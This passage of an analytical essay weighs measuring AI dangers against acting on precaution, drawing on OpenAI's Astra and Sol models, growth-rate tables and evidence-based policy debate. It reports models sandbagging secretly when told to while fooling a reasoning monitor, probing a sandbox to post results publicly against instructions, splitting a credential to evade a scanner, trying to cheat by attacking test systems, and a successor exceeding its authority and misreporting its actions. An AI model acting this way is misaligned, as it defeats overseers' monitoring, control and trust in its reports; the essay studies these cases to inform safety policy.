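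Some doubt remained about whether Astra met the threshold. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, while OpenAI describes successes by its own experts against one browser and one operating system. The final rating was still partly a judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious option.

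This is the only one of the three precautionary decisions that later tests clearly supported. OpenAI confirmed its suspicion in 25 days. If it had waited for confirmation before acting, staff would have kept running a Critical model in less secure systems for most of August.

OpenAI still restricts users. It limited advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers and warned that its monitoring might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. It promised to adjust the safeguards to reduce these interruptions, but Astra's ability to hide what it can do makes it harder to know when relaxing them is safe. When testers told Astra to underperform secretly on a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra did this only when instructed, but a low score would still be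 a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

### Tests built from incidents

In the Astra case, OpenAI at least knew which danger to test for. But in July 2026 it described a long-running model that had failed in ways the existing tests had missed. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring.

In one case, staff told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat, although the public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked their access to the internet. This model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its results publicly. In another case, a security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined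 them while its program was running.

Many safety controls for AI assistants check actions one at a time, so they can miss a bad sequence when each step looks acceptable. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence. When it replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

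A test built from an incident has an advantage over an ordinary new benchmark because the harmful behaviour it tests for has already happened. A connection to real harm is the hardest thing to show at the end of a measurement period. OpenAI also found that models that did better on these tests behaved more safely in use. These are good reasons to let such a test affect deployment decisions almost immediately, even without a baseline from people or other models.

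But the developer may train the model on situations like the incident, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added to the system card that a model isn't shown to be reliable in other settings just because no failures were observed.

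OpenAI later cancelled the October release of Astra's planned successor, which suggests that the caution was justified. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the successor exceeded its authority and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

Using incidents to improve a test works only if the first incident is tolerable. An unwanted post on GitHub is embarrassing, but nobody would accept a biological attack as a way to learn how to improve a test.

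### What waiting costs

Suppose a company releases a model every three months and decides not to set a threshold until it has tested three more, which takes nine months. If the test measures the length of task a model can complete, and that length doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, before the test affects deployment decisions.

A doubling time of four months may be too long for late 2026. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as in 2024–25, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time was four months in that earlier period, it would now be about two months.

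| Pace compared with 2024–25 | Doubling time | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 4.8 times |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.1 months | 7.6 times |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 23 times |
| 3 times as fast | 1.3 months | 108 times |

METR's estimate covers one developer's general progress, so it is only a rough guide to progress in hacking or virology. A model that can handle tasks 23 times as long is also not 23 times as dangerous. But smooth growth rates can hide sudden jumps. UK AISI tested how well models solve maths problems without writing out their reasoning. According to OpenAI, Sol solved problems that take a human 3.6 minutes half the time. Astra, which reached the public eight weeks later, had the same success rate on problems that take a human 30.9 minutes. UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before, which would inflate its figure.

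The invented company's models gain about 3 points a month on its cyber benchmark. Starting from 47%, the next three models would score roughly 56%, 65% and 74%. If the threshold turns out to be 62%, the second of these models will exceed it and go on sale while the company is still collecting data.

The company can shorten the wait. If faster progress also means a release every six weeks, three releases take four and a half months, and ability that doubles every two months again grows by a factor of 4.8. Running the test on older public models helps even more. If that provides enough data in six weeks, ability grows by a factor of only 1.7. A nine-month delay is therefore hard to defend when most of the data could come from models that already exist.

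### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Governments face the same choice when they write rules for AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want more evidence first. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI poses beyond those of other computer systems. Bommasani and 16 colleagues take a more moderate position and would require strong evidence of a risk before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures.

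Casper and colleagues reply that this demand can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of it and choose what to disclose, so waiting longer may not bring it out. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. Some risks also leave little trace before a disaster, however long people wait. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings.

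They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation, and point out that five of the 17 researchers had undeclared industry ties. That is a good reason to be suspicious of some people who ask for delay, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about any particular rule.

Opponents reply that a premature threshold restricts the wrong models. Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 50% in the cyber benchmark's first month. One model scores 53% because it found a shortcut in several tasks, and a more dangerous one scores 44% because its tools kept crashing. The rule delays the less dangerous model and clears the other, whose developer can now advertise the result. After a few such mistakes, developers and lawmakers will trust the test less, even when a repaired version gives a correct warning.

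Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers must go about their work, such as registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, but argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind sooner. If a registration rule covers the wrong model, the developer fills in some unnecessary forms. Critics worry that the information collected under these rules will lead to stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

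For new benchmarks, this distinction removes much of the conflict. A government can require developers to run a test, record every result and report it from the first day, because none of that depends on a correct threshold. It can wait until the threshold has been calibrated before using scores to block releases. The measurement period produces evidence that a voluntary system might never provide.

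Precaution can also prevent people from gathering evidence. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model because staff were using it, and a complete ban on using it would have prevented the discovery as well as the harm. For this reason, limited access under close monitoring is usually better than a ban, provided the first failure is unlikely to be catastrophic.

### When each course is better

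| | Measure first | Act first |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A failure would cause limited harm | A failure could kill many people |
| Reversibility | The company can withdraw the model and repair the damage | The damage is permanent, or anyone can download the model |
| Speed of progress | Models will stay well below the danger level during the measurement period | Models could pass the danger level before the period ends |
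| Cost of the safeguard | It would block much legitimate use | It is narrow and easy to remove |

For biological weapons, all four considerations favour acting first. The harm could be enormous and permanent, trials take longer than the time between model releases, and a filter can be limited to a small set of topics. Harmful manipulation is closer to the opposite case. A filter broad enough to stop it would also block ordinary political argument, and nobody knows what test score would justify that, so it makes more sense to measure the capability and watch for misuse.

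Astra's case was mixed because pausing work on a leading model is expensive. The pause was reasonable because OpenAI could run decisive tests within weeks and then resume the work. If the tests had needed a year, a full pause would have been much harder to justify, and tighter security with limited access would have been more realistic. The order matters even more with open-weight models, since a developer can add safeguards only before release.

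A company can also match the safeguard to the strength of the evidence. Extra monitoring is a small enough burden to start on a suspicion, while a long delay should require confirmation from experts. The emergency clause applies this approach to a single alarming result. The company should write down when it will review each safeguard and what evidence would end it. If the study is late, the safeguard should stay on, because otherwise the developer could end it by not finishing the study.

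The invented company has a model at 47% and three weeks until release. It could check the identity of customers who want help with hacking and monitor what they do. It could then release the model on time and commit to publishing the results of a controlled trial within six months. Its next two models will probably be out by then, so the same restrictions should apply to them from the start.
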